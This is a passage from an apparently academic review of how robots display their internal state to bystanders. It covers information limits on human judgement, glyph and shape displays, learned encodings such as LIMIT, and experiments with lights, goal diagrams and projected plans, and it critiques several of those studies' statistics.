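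However, mutual information does not measure whether an observer's answers are correct, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. An observer who always answers "stuck" when the robot is searching and "searching" when it is stuck scores as high as one who is always right, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the state from the answer.

### How many images a person can tell apart

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected experiments that tested this channel by increasing the number of signals. In one of them, Pollack played tones to listeners, who identified each tone with a number and then heard the correct answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. With 14 tones, each tone carried 3.8 bits, but each answer conveyed only about 2.5 of them, as much as if the listeners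 had identified six tones without error. Spreading the tones over a far wider range of pitches barely helped.

Other attributes had similar limits. On average, a single attribute conveyed 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Telling Ada's 27 states apart would take 4.75 bits if they were equally likely.

| What people judged | Bits received | Equivalent number of signals without error |
|---|---|---|
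| Curvature of a line (arc with a fixed chord) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Size | 2.8 | 7 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 9 or 10 |
| Size, brightness and hue, all changing together | 4.1 | 17 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six properties of a sound | 7.2 | about 150 |

Varying several attributes of a display conveys more information than varying one, but less than the sum of what each could convey alone. Two judgements of position on a line would add up to 6.5 bits, but people who located a dot in a square managed 4.6. People judge each attribute less accurately as the number of attributes grows.

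Listening tests favour coarse distinctions. In one test, sounds varied in six properties with five levels each, giving 15,625 possible sounds, or 13.9 bits, of which listeners received about half. In another, sounds varied in eight properties with only two levels each, and listeners received 6.9 of the 8 bits. A robot's light strip would therefore probably be easier to read if it combined a few attributes, each with two very different settings (steady or blinking, whole strip or one end), than if it used sixteen hues. Changing several attributes together also helps. Size, brightness and hue each conveyed about 2.7 bits on average when varied alone, but together they conveyed 4.1 bits when varied in step, even though the second and third attributes only repeated the information in the first.

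These limits apply to judging how much of something there is. Miller points out that people can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ in many ways at once. So having more than seven patterns did not in itself make Ada's patterns unreadable. But people in these experiments had nothing else to do, so a nurse who is also watching a patient will probably take in less information.

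### Faces and merged shapes

A display could make use of people's skill at recognising faces by drawing one. Chernoff faces are a kind of data glyph, a small picture that shows several values at once. They assign each variable to a facial feature, such as the length of the nose or the slant of the eyebrows. Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers with experiments on glyphs in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*. Faces performed better than circular glyphs, which show values as distances from a centre, in four of seven studies.

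Differences in the drawings and tasks seem to explain much of the disagreement. When people had to judge the pictures as wholes, faces beat circular glyphs drawn only as an outline but lost to those with spokes. An odd face also did not stand out at a glance. People took longer or made more mistakes as the number of faces grew, which suggests that they were checking them one by one. The faces were meant to draw on people's ordinary skill at recognising each other, but that skill does not seem to carry over to these drawings.

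Lee, Butavicius and Reilly (2003), in *Visualizations of binary data*, found that people answered slowly, inaccurately and with little confidence when using either Chernoff faces or star-shaped glyphs. They also tested two maps that placed similar objects close together. People answered faster and more confidently with both maps, but accurately with only one, because the other used a less suitable measure of similarity. If a display showed a robot's state as a point on a map of similar states, a poor measure of similarity could likewise make observers confident but wrong.

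These experiments used data sets rather than running machines. On a robot, a face would have another drawback, because a downturned mouth looks sad no matter which variable controls it.

A more abstract way to merge variables is to make each one a corner of a single shape. Wickens, Boles and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting* that this helps when the observer has to combine the variables into one judgement, but not when each variable calls for its own decision. In their experiment, eight students monitored two simulated systems, each with two changing inputs and an output that depended on them. At unpredictable moments, the rule linking the inputs to the output began to drift in one system, and the students had to say which system had failed. They could not detect the fault from any single value, because it lay in the relation between all three.

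The students detected failures faster when the values formed a polygon than when they appeared as separate bars. With the polygon they took an average of 3.9 seconds, compared with 5.1 for the bars, when the system added its inputs, and 3.0 seconds compared with 4.4 when the system multiplied them. The students had studied the equations and seen examples of failures, so the result is weak evidence about untrained observers.

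*Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* (1989) reports two studies that could not replicate or generalise the advantage of merged shapes. Bars did better than a merged shape when they had a strong emergent feature, a property of the whole picture that no single part has. For example, a designer might arrange three bars so that their tops form a straight line whenever the machine is working properly, and a kink in the line reveals a fault. *A comparison of the augmented bar display and the object display* adds that a merged shape can hinder people when its overall form is unrelated to the decision they have to make.

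Observers may not discover what a display feature means, even when the feature is well chosen. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992), in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, expected the display with the best-matched feature to help people detect failures, but found no difference in speed or accuracy among three displays. They suspected that people had not discovered what the feature meant, so they explained it to participants in a second experiment. Participants were then faster with one display than with the others, but it wasn't the display the researchers had predicted.

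There is no good reason to expect a display to be readable just because it merges several variables into one picture. The people around a robot also want to know different things. If a shape stays symmetrical while everything is normal, a nurse could use it to decide whether to call someone, but a technician would still want to see which variable had changed.

### Four kinds of encoding

Telling images apart is separate from knowing what they mean. An observer might distinguish eight fractals perfectly on the first day and still get no information about the robot. Encodings differ mainly in how much of their meaning people have to learn and in what the designer can express.

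| Encoding | Example for the corridor robot | What the observer has to learn | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | a certain fractal means "computing a new route" | every link between image and state | any state, including ones with no visible counterpart |
| Icon | a picture of a lift means "waiting for the lift" | which aspect of the object matters | mostly objects and familiar actions |
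| Metaphor | gathering clouds mean growing uncertainty about the route | which quality the picture stands for | degrees and gradual changes |
| Drawing in place | a line on the floor marks the planned path | little beyond the fact that the line belongs to the robot | places, directions and distances |

Drawing a signal at the place it refers to removes a step that the other encodings require. If an arrow on the robot's screen points left, a nurse facing the robot has to work out whether it means the nurse's left or the robot's. A line on the floor shows the direction without that step. However, some states, such as a motor fault, have no obvious place on the floor where they could be drawn.

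Metaphors need little explanation at first, but observers may later read more into them than they were meant to show. In *Airy*, the artwork with the two robot arms, a storm stood for poor timing but looked like a quarrel. Icons can also be misread, because a picture of a lift could mean that the robot is waiting for one, has just left one or has classed the lift as broken.

*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2024) cites two earlier studies at opposite ends of a range from signals that are easy to learn to signals that can convey a lot. In one, people quickly understood a robot that projected its planned path onto the floor. In the other, researchers trained people to recognise 500 English words from patterns of touch on the skin. The touch code took practice, but it could convey far more than a path.

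Miller's account of telegraph operators suggests how people become fluent in an arbitrary code. A beginner hears every dot and dash separately, but with practice hears letters, then words and whole phrases. This grouping takes time to become automatic. When Sidney Smith taught people to regroup strings of zeros and ones into larger units, five or ten minutes of study improved their recall less than he and Miller had expected. After drilling himself thoroughly, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits.

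A test on first viewing will therefore favour icons and drawings in place, perhaps by a wide margin, and will not show what an arbitrary code could convey after a month. A code that takes that long to learn might help a technician who sees the robot every day, but not a visitor who meets it once.

### What grouping hides

A robot has far more microscopic states than anyone could learn, so the designer has to group them, whatever encoding the display uses. Grouping states by how often they occur or how much information they carry can hide the ones that matter most.

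Suppose the corridor robot stops 1,000 times. It is waiting for a lift in 700 cases and computing a route in 280, and a motor has failed in 20. Three separate images would carry 0.99 bits per stop. If the designer has room for only two images, there are three ways to group the states:

| First image | Second image | Information per stop | Faults that the display singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | computing or fault | 0.88 bits | none |
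| computing | waiting or fault | 0.86 bits | none |
| fault | waiting or computing | 0.14 bits | all 20 |

A designer who maximised information would choose the first row, which preserves almost 90% of it. But only 20 of the 300 cases that show the second image would be faults, or about 7%, so an observer who saw it would reasonably walk on and miss all 20. The third row preserves only about 14% of the information, but it is the only one that helps the nurse decide whether to call a technician.

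Mutual information weights each distinction by how much uncertainty it removes, regardless of what depends on it, and rare states contribute little to the average. The nurse does the same thing whether the robot is waiting or computing, so the distinction that carries most of the information is almost useless to her.

For a display aimed at bystanders, it makes more sense to group states by the response they call for. Someone who wants to predict the robot's movements would need different groups, because waiting usually ends with the robot entering the lift, while computing may end with it turning round. If there are only three states, each can have its own image, since people can easily tell three images apart. If a machine has dozens of states, the designer has to decide whose decisions the display should support before running any clustering algorithm.

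### An encoding learned from the observer

Christie and Losey let software find the encoding. In their running example, a person is searching a room for a lost phone. The interface has the phone's location $\theta$ and controls two strips of lights, which are the person's only clue. No designer decides what the lights mean. The software, called LIMIT, adjusts them so that the person's movements depend as much as possible on where the phone is. Its target is the mutual information between the movement $a$ and the location $\theta$, given the person's current position $s$:

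$$I(a;\theta \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s,\theta)$$

The first term is large if people set off from the same spot in many different directions across many searches. The second is small if they always set off in the same direction when the phone is in the same place.

The software cannot compute this quantity directly. It would need to know how the person responds to every possible signal, and the calculation is intractable when locations, lights and movements all vary continuously. LIMIT uses three small neural networks to approximate it:

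1. The interface network $D$ takes the person's position and the phone's location and produces a light signal.
2. A model of the person, $M$, takes the position and the signal and predicts the person's next movement.
3. A decoder, $G$, takes a series of predicted positions and movements, $\tau$, and estimates where the phone is.

Training reduces the sum of two errors over the recorded data:

$$\sum \left\| a - M\big(s, D(s,\theta)\big) \right\|^2 + \sum \left\| \theta - G\big(\tau(s,\theta)\big) \right\|^2$$

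The first error is the gap between the movement the person made and the movement the model predicts. The second is the gap between the phone's real location and the decoder's estimate. If two locations led to the same predicted movements, the decoder could not tell them apart, so reducing the second error tends to lead the interface to give them different signals.

During a search, the software displays a signal, records the person's movement and keeps retraining the networks, giving much more weight to recent data. At the end, the person learns where the phone was. This lets the software change its signals and the person change how they interpret them.

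The person's part in this is essential because the target, like mutual information, can be at its maximum even when the person responds wrongly to the signal. Suppose the lights turn blue whenever the phone is on the right, and the person always responds to blue by walking left. Their movements reveal the location perfectly, so the target is at its maximum, but they never find the phone. Christie and Losey rely on the person to notice this and reverse their interpretation.

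The first error, as printed, also has a loophole because it leaves out the signal that the person actually saw. It measures only how well the interface and the model of the person together reproduce the recorded movement. If both networks reversed the meaning of every signal at once, the error would stay the same while the real person got lost. Training in small steps probably makes such a jump unlikely, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

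Christie and Losey first tested a pre-trained encoding online. For each signal, 37 participants saw two coloured bars, clicked where they thought the phone was and then saw its real location. Their guesses were closer with LIMIT than with an encoding that mixed the coordinates at random, and they rated LIMIT as more intuitive. The encoding did not adapt to them, so this test shows only that its signals were easier to learn than those of the random encoding.

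In a second study, 11 people used interfaces that did adapt. They moved a robot arm by following the pitch of a note, searched a room with the two light strips, and corrected another movement of the arm by feeling three air-filled bags change pressure. The study compared LIMIT with a method that searched for the most rewarding signals and, unlike LIMIT, had access to the goal of the task.

| Interface | Searches per method | Final error with LIMIT | Distance and time with LIMIT |
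|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | no significant difference | both lower |
| Lights | 10 | lower | no significant difference |
| Air-filled bags | 5 | no significant difference | both lower |

Only the lights, the one visual display, led people significantly closer to the right place. The statistical tests treat each search as an independent observation, but the 110 searches with the lights came from 11 people, so the differences look more certain than they are.

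More importantly, neither study tested a sensible fixed code explained in a sentence, such as one strip for left and right and the other for forward and back. A designer would otherwise use a code like this, and it might have beaten all the encodings tested. The results support LIMIT as a way to learn a code from scratch, but they don't yet give a reason to prefer learned codes over fixed ones.

The test closest to a state display was a simulation in which an automated car on a two-lane road signalled which of four policies it was following, such as always staying in the right lane or merging into the other driver's lane. Each policy is an intention in the sense used here. Simulated drivers learned to interpret the signals, and their collision rate approached zero. Real drivers may not adapt the same way, and they can't learn through repeated collisions.

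Christie and Losey also acknowledge that people sometimes ought to do the same thing whatever the hidden information is. A driver should not brake for a pedestrian on the opposite pavement, but LIMIT might learn to provoke a reaction because it measures reactions. Similarly, the nurse should walk past the robot whether it is waiting or computing. Christie and Losey suggest adding the task's goal to the training, which would make the method less independent of any particular task.

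### When each observer has a private code

In further simulations, Christie and Losey gave two copies of the same trained interface to two simulated people who responded to signals differently. The copies ended up using different signals for the same information. Adapting to each person this way suits a wristband or a headset, but a screen in a corridor has to show everyone the same image.

Private codes also make it harder for people to help each other. A nurse could not tell a new colleague what a pattern means, and a manual could not list the meanings. If two people had each learned a random code for the same eight states, each would read the other's display correctly only about one time in eight. Mutual information would not reveal these errors, because the answers would still correspond one-to-one to the states.

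In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*, Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024) studied how far personal codes diverge, using sounds instead of images. Their software chose among 27 sounds to convey that a robot was stuck, making progress or finished. The sounds differed in speed, number of beats and whether the pitch rose or fell. After each sound, participants said which state they thought it meant and how confident they were. The software raised the sound's score for a correct answer and lowered it for a wrong one, changing it more when the participant was more confident. It then picked sounds that had high scores or that it had rarely tried.

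The 24 participants identified the states more accurately after this training. They also became more accurate with a second robot, which used the same variations on a different basic sound. But no group spent the same time practising with fixed sounds, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than from the personal code.

When the software began with no preference, people ended up with quite varied codes after an average of about 40 rounds. Starting with sounds that earlier users had suggested reduced the average to between 16 and 18 rounds and made the codes more alike. The similarity is partly a result of the procedure, since the software tried the suggested sounds first and stopped once people consistently understood them. Still, it shows that many people can manage with a similar code if they start from one.

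Roy and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a common code and adapting it to individuals. A shared display could keep the common code without adapting it. Several volunteers found the training long and repetitive, and someone passing a robot in a corridor has even less reason to complete it.

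## Experiments with observers who see a robot's display for the first time

A person who passes a robot in a corridor has to interpret its display using what they already know. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them a robot and its display with little or no explanation. Some displays use lights, icons or diagrams to represent the robot's state in code. Others draw the robot's plans directly in the room, for example by projecting them onto a table. The evidence that these drawings work better for newcomers is weaker than one might expect, partly because studies of the two kinds of display measured different things.

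### Lights on a service robot

CoBot is a mobile robot that escorts people through a multi-floor building and asks passers-by for help at the lifts. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes how its software translates its state into light. A feature that is either true or false, such as "blocked by an obstacle", selects the type of animation, such as a blink or a slow fade. A variable such as speed then adjusts the details. On one of CoBot's two light strips, the left or right part lights up before a turn, and the rest is green at low speed, orange at medium speed and red at high speed.

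On the robot that Schreiter and colleagues tested, red meant an error or a blocked path. CoBot uses red differently, so someone who had learned one robot's code would misread the other's. A newcomer who sees red on CoBot while it is moving quickly may think it is broken.

Several features can also be true at once, but a strip can show only one, so Baraka and Veloso rank them. "Blocked by an obstacle" comes before "asking for help at a lift", which comes before "escorting someone". The ranking is sensible, but a correct display can still be incomplete. For example, a bystander who sees the "blocked" signal doesn't learn that a visitor is waiting behind the robot.

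Baraka and Veloso began choosing the animations by surveying eight CoBot developers, who watched videos of scenarios that the researchers had described in detail. People who already know what a robot is doing may find a signal fitting even if a stranger could not interpret it, so animations chosen this way still have to be tested on strangers.

Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016), in *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions*, ran such a test online with three animations, each in three scenarios. Their results suggest that lights help people tell from a distance what a robot is doing when there are few other clues. This is plausible, since someone who sees a robot in front of a closed lift door can probably guess without a light that it is waiting. It also means the measured benefit of a display depends on how much observers can tell from the scene alone.

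Baraka and Veloso also describe a small experiment in which the lights influenced people's behaviour in ways that improved the robot's performance, and *Effective Non-Verbal Communication for Mobile Robots using Expressive Lights* reports a positive effect on behaviour in the real world. These effects matter because CoBot depends on help from strangers. They are weaker evidence that people can read the lights, since a flashing light could attract a helper who doesn't know what it means.

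### Lights against speech and gestures

Schreiter and colleagues compared the lights on their robot with a much richer signal. They mounted NAO, a small humanoid robot, on the same wheeled base, and it communicated the same messages by moving and speaking. In an online survey, 97 people saw both kinds of signal, as did 139 people in the museum. The percentages below combine the two settings. Random guessing among the six answers would be correct about 17% of the time.

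| Message | Lights | Correct | Small robot | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | white pulse | 39% | waves and says it needs assistance | 85% |
| About to turn left | yellow light sweeps along the strip | 33% | looks and points left, says "Turning left." | 77% |
| Internal error | red pulse | 77% | shakes its head, crosses its arms, says something went wrong | 91% |
| Path blocked | red pulse | 77% | points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 54% |

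Almost a quarter of the answers were wrong even when the small robot announced its turn in words. Some people may not have heard it or understood English, and others may have clicked the wrong answer. Such errors probably affected the answers about the lights too, so 33% somewhat understates how clear the yellow light was. The yellow light still did far worse than the spoken announcement, although it imitated a car's indicator. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that the signal loses its meaning outside traffic.

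The lights' higher score in the last row is probably an effect of the answer list. The list had no option for a blocked path, and the analysis treated "an error occurred" as the correct interpretation. Most people took the red pulse to mean "error", so it scored well. Someone who understood that the small robot was asking for help could reasonably have chosen "tried to get attention" instead. Only 28% chose "error" when the small robot pointed at the obstacle without speaking.

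The list didn't include directions either, so participants could answer that the robot had "announced to turn", but not which way. A person who expected the wrong direction would have been counted as correct and might then have stepped into the robot's path.

The study also had no condition in which the robot did the same things without any signal. In the turning scenario, for example, the robot drove forward and paused before signalling, so it is hard to know how many people would have guessed "turn" or "error" from the pause alone. An experimenter triggered the signals by remote control, so the results apply to signals that are always correct and well timed.

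### A live diagram of a robot's goals

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, did include a group without a display, and their display ran on data from the robot's actual decision-making. Their robot, a small tracked vehicle called R5, searches an area for people. Its software has six goals in order of priority:

| Goal | When it becomes active | What the robot does |
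|---|---|---|
| Sleep | priority rises over time, but only near an obstacle | shuts down for a fixed time to save power |
| Protect Motors | the motors draw too much current | stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | the robot moves without scanning ahead | starts scanning |
| Detect Human | a sensor picks up heat that could come from a person | moves and flashes lights so that the person moves too, which confirms the detection |
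| Emergency Avoid | an obstacle is very close | reverses and turns |
| Roam | whenever the robot is not asleep | drives around and avoids obstacles |

As with the delivery robot in the hospital corridor, an observer who sees R5 stop may not know whether it needs help. R5 stops both when it goes to sleep and when its motors are overloaded, but it needs help only if the motors are overloaded. The display showed the robot's plan as a tree diagram, and each labelled goal lit up when it became active.

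In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, 22 without the diagram and 23 with it. They then explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher who did not know which group each answer came from gave it zero, one or two points. Wortham and colleagues dropped one ambiguous question, which left a maximum score of six. Free answers have no chance level, so the group without the diagram is the baseline. That group averaged 1.86 points, and the group with the diagram averaged 3.39.

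This is a large improvement, though the second group still missed more than two fifths of the points. People were poor judges of their own understanding. When asked whether they understood the robot's objective, 68% of those without the diagram and 74% of those with it said yes. This difference was far smaller than the difference in their scores, so relying on that question alone would have greatly understated the diagram's effect. The diagram didn't make the robot seem more intelligent, although 65% of those who saw it said the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of the others.

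Wortham and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. They put R5 in a pen with obstacles and, over three days, alternated between showing the diagram on a large monitor and leaving the monitor off. Visitors watched for at least three minutes and filled in the same questionnaire. Among 55 adults, those who saw the diagram again gave significantly more accurate answers. The published statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, almost the same as online. The time of the visit determined each person's group, and those who saw the diagram were younger on average (40 compared with 48) and more often had a science or engineering degree (9 people compared with 5). This could explain part of the difference, but not why the result matches the online experiment, where the researchers had balanced the groups in advance.

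It is less clear what in the display helped the participants. The goals had labels in plain English, and anyone who reads "Detect Human" next to a robot can mostly work out its task. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud instead, and understanding improved about as much as with the visual display. *Using Other Minds* reports significant improvements from both versions in a diverse, international sample. Since speech worked about as well as a picture, the benefit probably comes mostly from naming the robot's goals rather than from seeing them.

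An unlit diagram with the same labels would have been a useful comparison. If people who saw it had scored just as well, the lights would have added nothing to their scores, and a printed list of goals next to the robot would have been enough.

### The same diagram with and without live data

Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) made nearly the same comparison with a different robot in *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency*. They showed every participant a diagram of a simulated robot's control software. Half saw a static diagram, while the other half saw one that changed as the robot worked. In the changing diagram, conditions turned green when met and red when not, and the robot's current behaviour grew larger. Everyone watched an instruction video of more than eight minutes, then had 30 minutes to lead the robot through an apartment and teach it the names of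 three areas by typing commands. Half of each group also worked through a tutorial in which they programmed the robot's behaviour.

Afterwards, the 81 participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the software worked. The live diagram did not significantly improve their scores, even on questions about the processes it displayed. However, the test may have been too hard to detect an improvement. Each question had three options, so guessing would give 33%, and people with neither the live diagram nor the tutorial averaged 39%, even though the video had covered all the answers.

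The results of the task itself look better for the live diagram, but they are uncertain:

| Group | Taught the robot all three areas |
|---|---|
| Static diagram, no tutorial | 13 of 20 |
| Live diagram, no tutorial | 17 of 21 |
| Static diagram, tutorial | 12 of 20 |
| Live diagram, tutorial | 12 of 20 |

Hindemith and colleagues take the second row as a sign that the live diagram taught people something the questions did not detect. They did not test the difference, which amounts to about three more people than expected from the success rate in the first row. Among those who completed the tutorial, the live diagram made no difference. One other result favours the live diagram, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Successful participants with the diagram moved their on-screen figure out of the robot's sight 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for the others. A live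 display of the robot's sensors should help people avoid this kind of mistake.

The comparison with R5 is imperfect because this diagram was far more complicated and the questions were about the software instead of the robot's purpose. Still, it suggests that live data add less than one might expect from the 2017 results.

### When a display needs an explanation

In an earlier online study, *Why robots should be technical* (2020), Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues tested an instruction video and a display, separately and together. Their 122 participants watched videos in which a man or woman tried to teach a robot the name of a cup. The instruction video explained that the robot identified objects by black-and-white markers, recognised only certain sentences and required the steps in a fixed order. The display showed the robot's camera image with coloured boxes around the markers, a chat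 window with the sentences it had recognised, and an icon for its current state, such as listening or scanning.

Participants first saw a successful interaction and then three failures, each of which they had to explain. In one, the person held the cup with its marker hidden from the camera. In another, the person said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", and the robot's software could not interpret the sentence. In the third, the person named the cup before showing it.

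| Group | People | Correct explanations overall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | baseline |
| Instruction video only | 38 | no significant difference from baseline |
| Display only | 29 | no significant difference from baseline |
| Both | 31 | significantly more than in every other group |

The 2020 paper goes further and concludes that the display on its own made people worse at explaining errors. Its statistics don't support this, because the group with only the display did not differ significantly from the baseline for any of the three failures or for all of them together. There is clearer evidence that the display helped people who had seen the instruction video, since those with both did better than those with only the video.

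The failed sentence suggests why. The display showed "It is a cup" in a red speech bubble, so viewers could see that the robot's software had recorded the right words but rejected them. To explain the rejection, they also had to know that the robot accepted only certain phrases, a rule they could learn from the video.

Observers needed no such introduction to R5's diagram, probably because the names of the goals explained what the robot was trying to do. The questions were also easier to answer from the display. When "Sleep" was lit up, it explained why the robot stopped, whereas no icon in the 2020 display indicated that the robot accepted only fixed sentences.

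Hindemith and colleagues also found that participants who explained all three failures rated the robot as less human-like than those who explained none. This fits the concern behind Ada's fractals that comparing robots to humans misleads people, but the cause could also run the other way, with participants seeing the robot as less human-like because they understood its failures.

### Drawing a plan where it will happen

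A robot's display needs much less explaining if it shows the plan in the place where the robot will carry it out. *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor, 2023) describes two earlier systems that did this with headsets. Walker and colleagues (2018) showed the path and navigation points of an indoor drone, and Rosen and colleagues (2019) showed a robot's workspace and planned trajectory. Headsets can cause fatigue or nausea, and every observer needs one, which rules them out for a hospital corridor, whereas a projector shows everyone the same image.

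Sonawani and colleagues tested two kinds of projection on a table that a person shared with a robot arm. The person had to remove 12 of 18 cubes while the robot removed the other six. One type of projection marked the robot's next cube with a red half-disc for one second. The other showed a moving image of the arm making each movement one second before the real arm did. Each of the 22 participants worked with no projection, with each type alone and with both together, in random order.

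Without projections, people finished an average of 7.1 seconds after the robot, compared with 1.2 seconds with both projections. The disc alone cut this delay by 56%, to about three seconds, and the virtual arm alone made no significant difference. People also reported less mental demand with both projections than with none.

The difference in finishing time may not be significant, because the printed p-values appear to be uncorrected, although Sonawani and colleagues write that they corrected them for the number of comparisons. Correcting for six comparisons means multiplying each value by six, up to a maximum of 1. With 42 values, many well above 0.2, some should have reached that maximum, but none did. If the values are uncorrected, correcting them raises the p-value for both projections compared with none from 0.010 to 0.06, and the one for the disc from 0.048 to 0.29. Neither difference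 in finishing time would then be significant, but the reduction in mental demand still would be.

The measure is also flawed because it subtracts the person's finishing time from the robot's, so a slow robot makes the person look fast. The robot's speed varied a great deal by design. This random variation should not favour any one projection in the long run, but with 22 people it adds a lot of noise.

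To find out whether the projections influenced people at all, Sonawani and colleagues calculated transfer entropy. This is related to mutual information, but it deals with events over time. Let $X$ record when a cue appears and $Y$ record when the person picks up a cube:

$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the person will pick up a cube now, given when they did so before. The second is the uncertainty that remains if one also knows when the cues appeared. If the cues affect the timing of people's actions, the second term is smaller. To correct for chance, the researchers repeated the calculation with 100 shuffled versions of the cue times and subtracted the average from the original result.

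| Projection | Real arm stops | Virtual arm stops | Disc appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0097 | | |
| Disc | 0.0092 | | 0.0130 |
| Virtual arm | 0.0048 | 0.0086 | |
| Both | 0.0118 | 0.0148 | 0.0042 |

According to the paper's text, the virtual arm's value when projected alone (0.0086) was higher than the real arm's value without projections, but in the table it is lower. The highest value was the virtual arm's when both projections were on. The disc had much less influence in that condition than it did alone, perhaps because people timed their actions by the arm and used the disc only to see which cube was next.

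Transfer entropy can't confirm that, because it uses only timing. A disc that appeared at the same moments but always marked the wrong cube could have produced the same value, for instance if people learned to wait whenever they saw it. To test whether people read the disc, the researchers could have paused the task after each cue and asked which cube the robot would take. With six robot cubes left, random guesses would be right one time in six.

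*Robot Learning to Communicate through Projected Visual Abstractions* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand that forms pictures with its shadow, but reports no test of whether observers can read them. The hand has 21 movable joints and a soft skin that keeps light from leaking between the fingers. Its software learned in simulation which shadow each hand position produces, and it searches for a position whose shadow matches a given picture. The 61 target pictures included hand gestures from American Sign Language and frames from videos of a raven and a wolf.

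Yan and colleagues measured success by how similar the shadow was to the target picture, and report no test with human observers. Their software gave extra weight to details such as eyes and moving wings, which they assumed matter most to viewers. A simple test would be to show the shadows of the 26 sign-language gestures to people who know the language and ask them to identify each one. Guesses would be right about 4% of the time. Even if viewers identified every shadow, the hand would not be a state display, because people choose the target pictures and the shadows don't depend on what the robot is sensing or planning.

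### Less to learn, or a better place?

The studies of coded displays and of images in the scene have almost no measure in common:

| Test of reading | Lights, icons and diagrams | Images in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the current state | 33% to 77% correct with the lights in the table above | no result |
| Predicting the next action | people recognised a coming turn, but did not have to give its direction | people may have worked faster alongside the robot |
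| Noticing a mismatch between display and behaviour | no result | no result |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | CoBot's animations appeared in three scenarios each, but without predictions after a learning phase | no result |

Sonawani and colleagues mention one direct comparison, a 2016 study in which people worked with a robot that used text, a monitor or a projection. Users found the projection more reliable and effective. This mostly shows what people preferred, and the work on ratings discussed earlier is a reason not to treat such preferences as proof that people read the display better.

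If projected plans have an advantage over signals such as a yellow light for a turn, the main reason does not seem to be that they look like the coming movement and so leave less to learn. If it were, the virtual arm, which shows the robot reaching for a cube, should have clearly beaten the red disc, which doesn't resemble a grasping movement and depends on a rule (the robot will take the marked cube next). The disc did slightly better on finishing time and the virtual arm slightly better on reported workload, but neither difference was significant.

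Both projections appeared on the table, where people were already looking for their next cube, and both referred directly to objects there. The location may matter more than the resemblance. This conclusion is tentative, since there were only 22 participants, and the disc's rule was so simple that people could probably learn it within a few cubes. A fair test would also show the same disc and virtual arm on a separate monitor. If the virtual arm remained useful there and the disc did not, resemblance would be the better explanation.

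Projected plans are also easier to understand than most state displays, because they show movements that people can check moments later. They show where a robot will go, but not why. R5's visitors would have learned from a line on the floor that the robot was about to drive towards a person, but very little about whether it was searching for people or just roaming.

There is no obvious way to show a motor fault with a projection on the floor, and an empty floor could equally mean that the robot is waiting for a lift or that the projector's lamp has burned out. The nurse would learn more from a red light, which most people in the museum and the online survey connected with an error without instruction.

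A designer could show uncertainty about a route on the floor, for instance as a path that becomes wider and fainter, but a newcomer could easily take this to mean that the robot needs more space. People would then have to learn what the path means, as they do with the codes on a light strip. In the experiment, the virtual arm moved one second ahead of the real one, or about 44 centimetres at the arm's average speed. A longer preview would give people more time to react, but it would also show more movements that the robot later abandons because something has changed.

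For this reason, a robot among strangers probably needs both kinds of signal. Schreiter and colleagues similarly recommend simple lights to show the robot's condition, and speech and gestures to show what it is about to do. Their evidence for the lights comes mainly from one colour, red, and a designer who also used red for high speed, as on CoBot, would lose that colour's advantage.

### From videos to real robots

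Online studies make a display easier to read. The video starts just before the signal, with the camera pointed at it, and in the survey by Schreiter and colleagues people could replay it. In the museum, groups of 5 to 30 people watched the robot once, from different angles. Legibility dropped more there for the lights than for the small robot's speech and gestures, probably because people can hear a voice while looking elsewhere.

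The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The average legibility of the small robot's signals over both settings was 0.55, but the published percentages for its individual messages would average about 0.61 even if nobody had recognised its idle pose. Schreiter and colleagues probably calculated the two sets of figures on different bases.

R5's diagram helped as much in the science centre as online, whereas the lights did much worse in the museum. The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. Wortham and colleagues measured the difference between people with and without a display in each setting, which can stay the same even if everybody understands less when they see the real robot. Schreiter and colleagues compared the scores themselves and had no group without a signal. The diagram also stood still on a large monitor, and the researchers had invited people to sit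 down and watch.

Simulation has its own problems. In the 2021 study, each participant's figure jumped to wherever they clicked, and participants communicated with the robot through a chat window. Several treated the robot as a chatbot that answers everything. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that the chat window gave them this idea. If so, some of the confusion came from the test environment and would not have occurred with a robot in the room.

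Participants in all the tests with real robots knew they were supposed to watch the robot or work with it. In the street study of a robot with a hidden screen, most passers-by ignored it at first, so a light that 77% of people interpret correctly when asked may still go unnoticed in a corridor.

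## Experiments on training and repeated exposure

Newcomers have to rely on what they already know, but van der Vyver and colleagues claimed that people can learn to read an unfamiliar display by watching it. To test this, researchers have to teach people a code or show it to them many times, then determine how much of any improvement is due to the display.

### Separating the display from the machine

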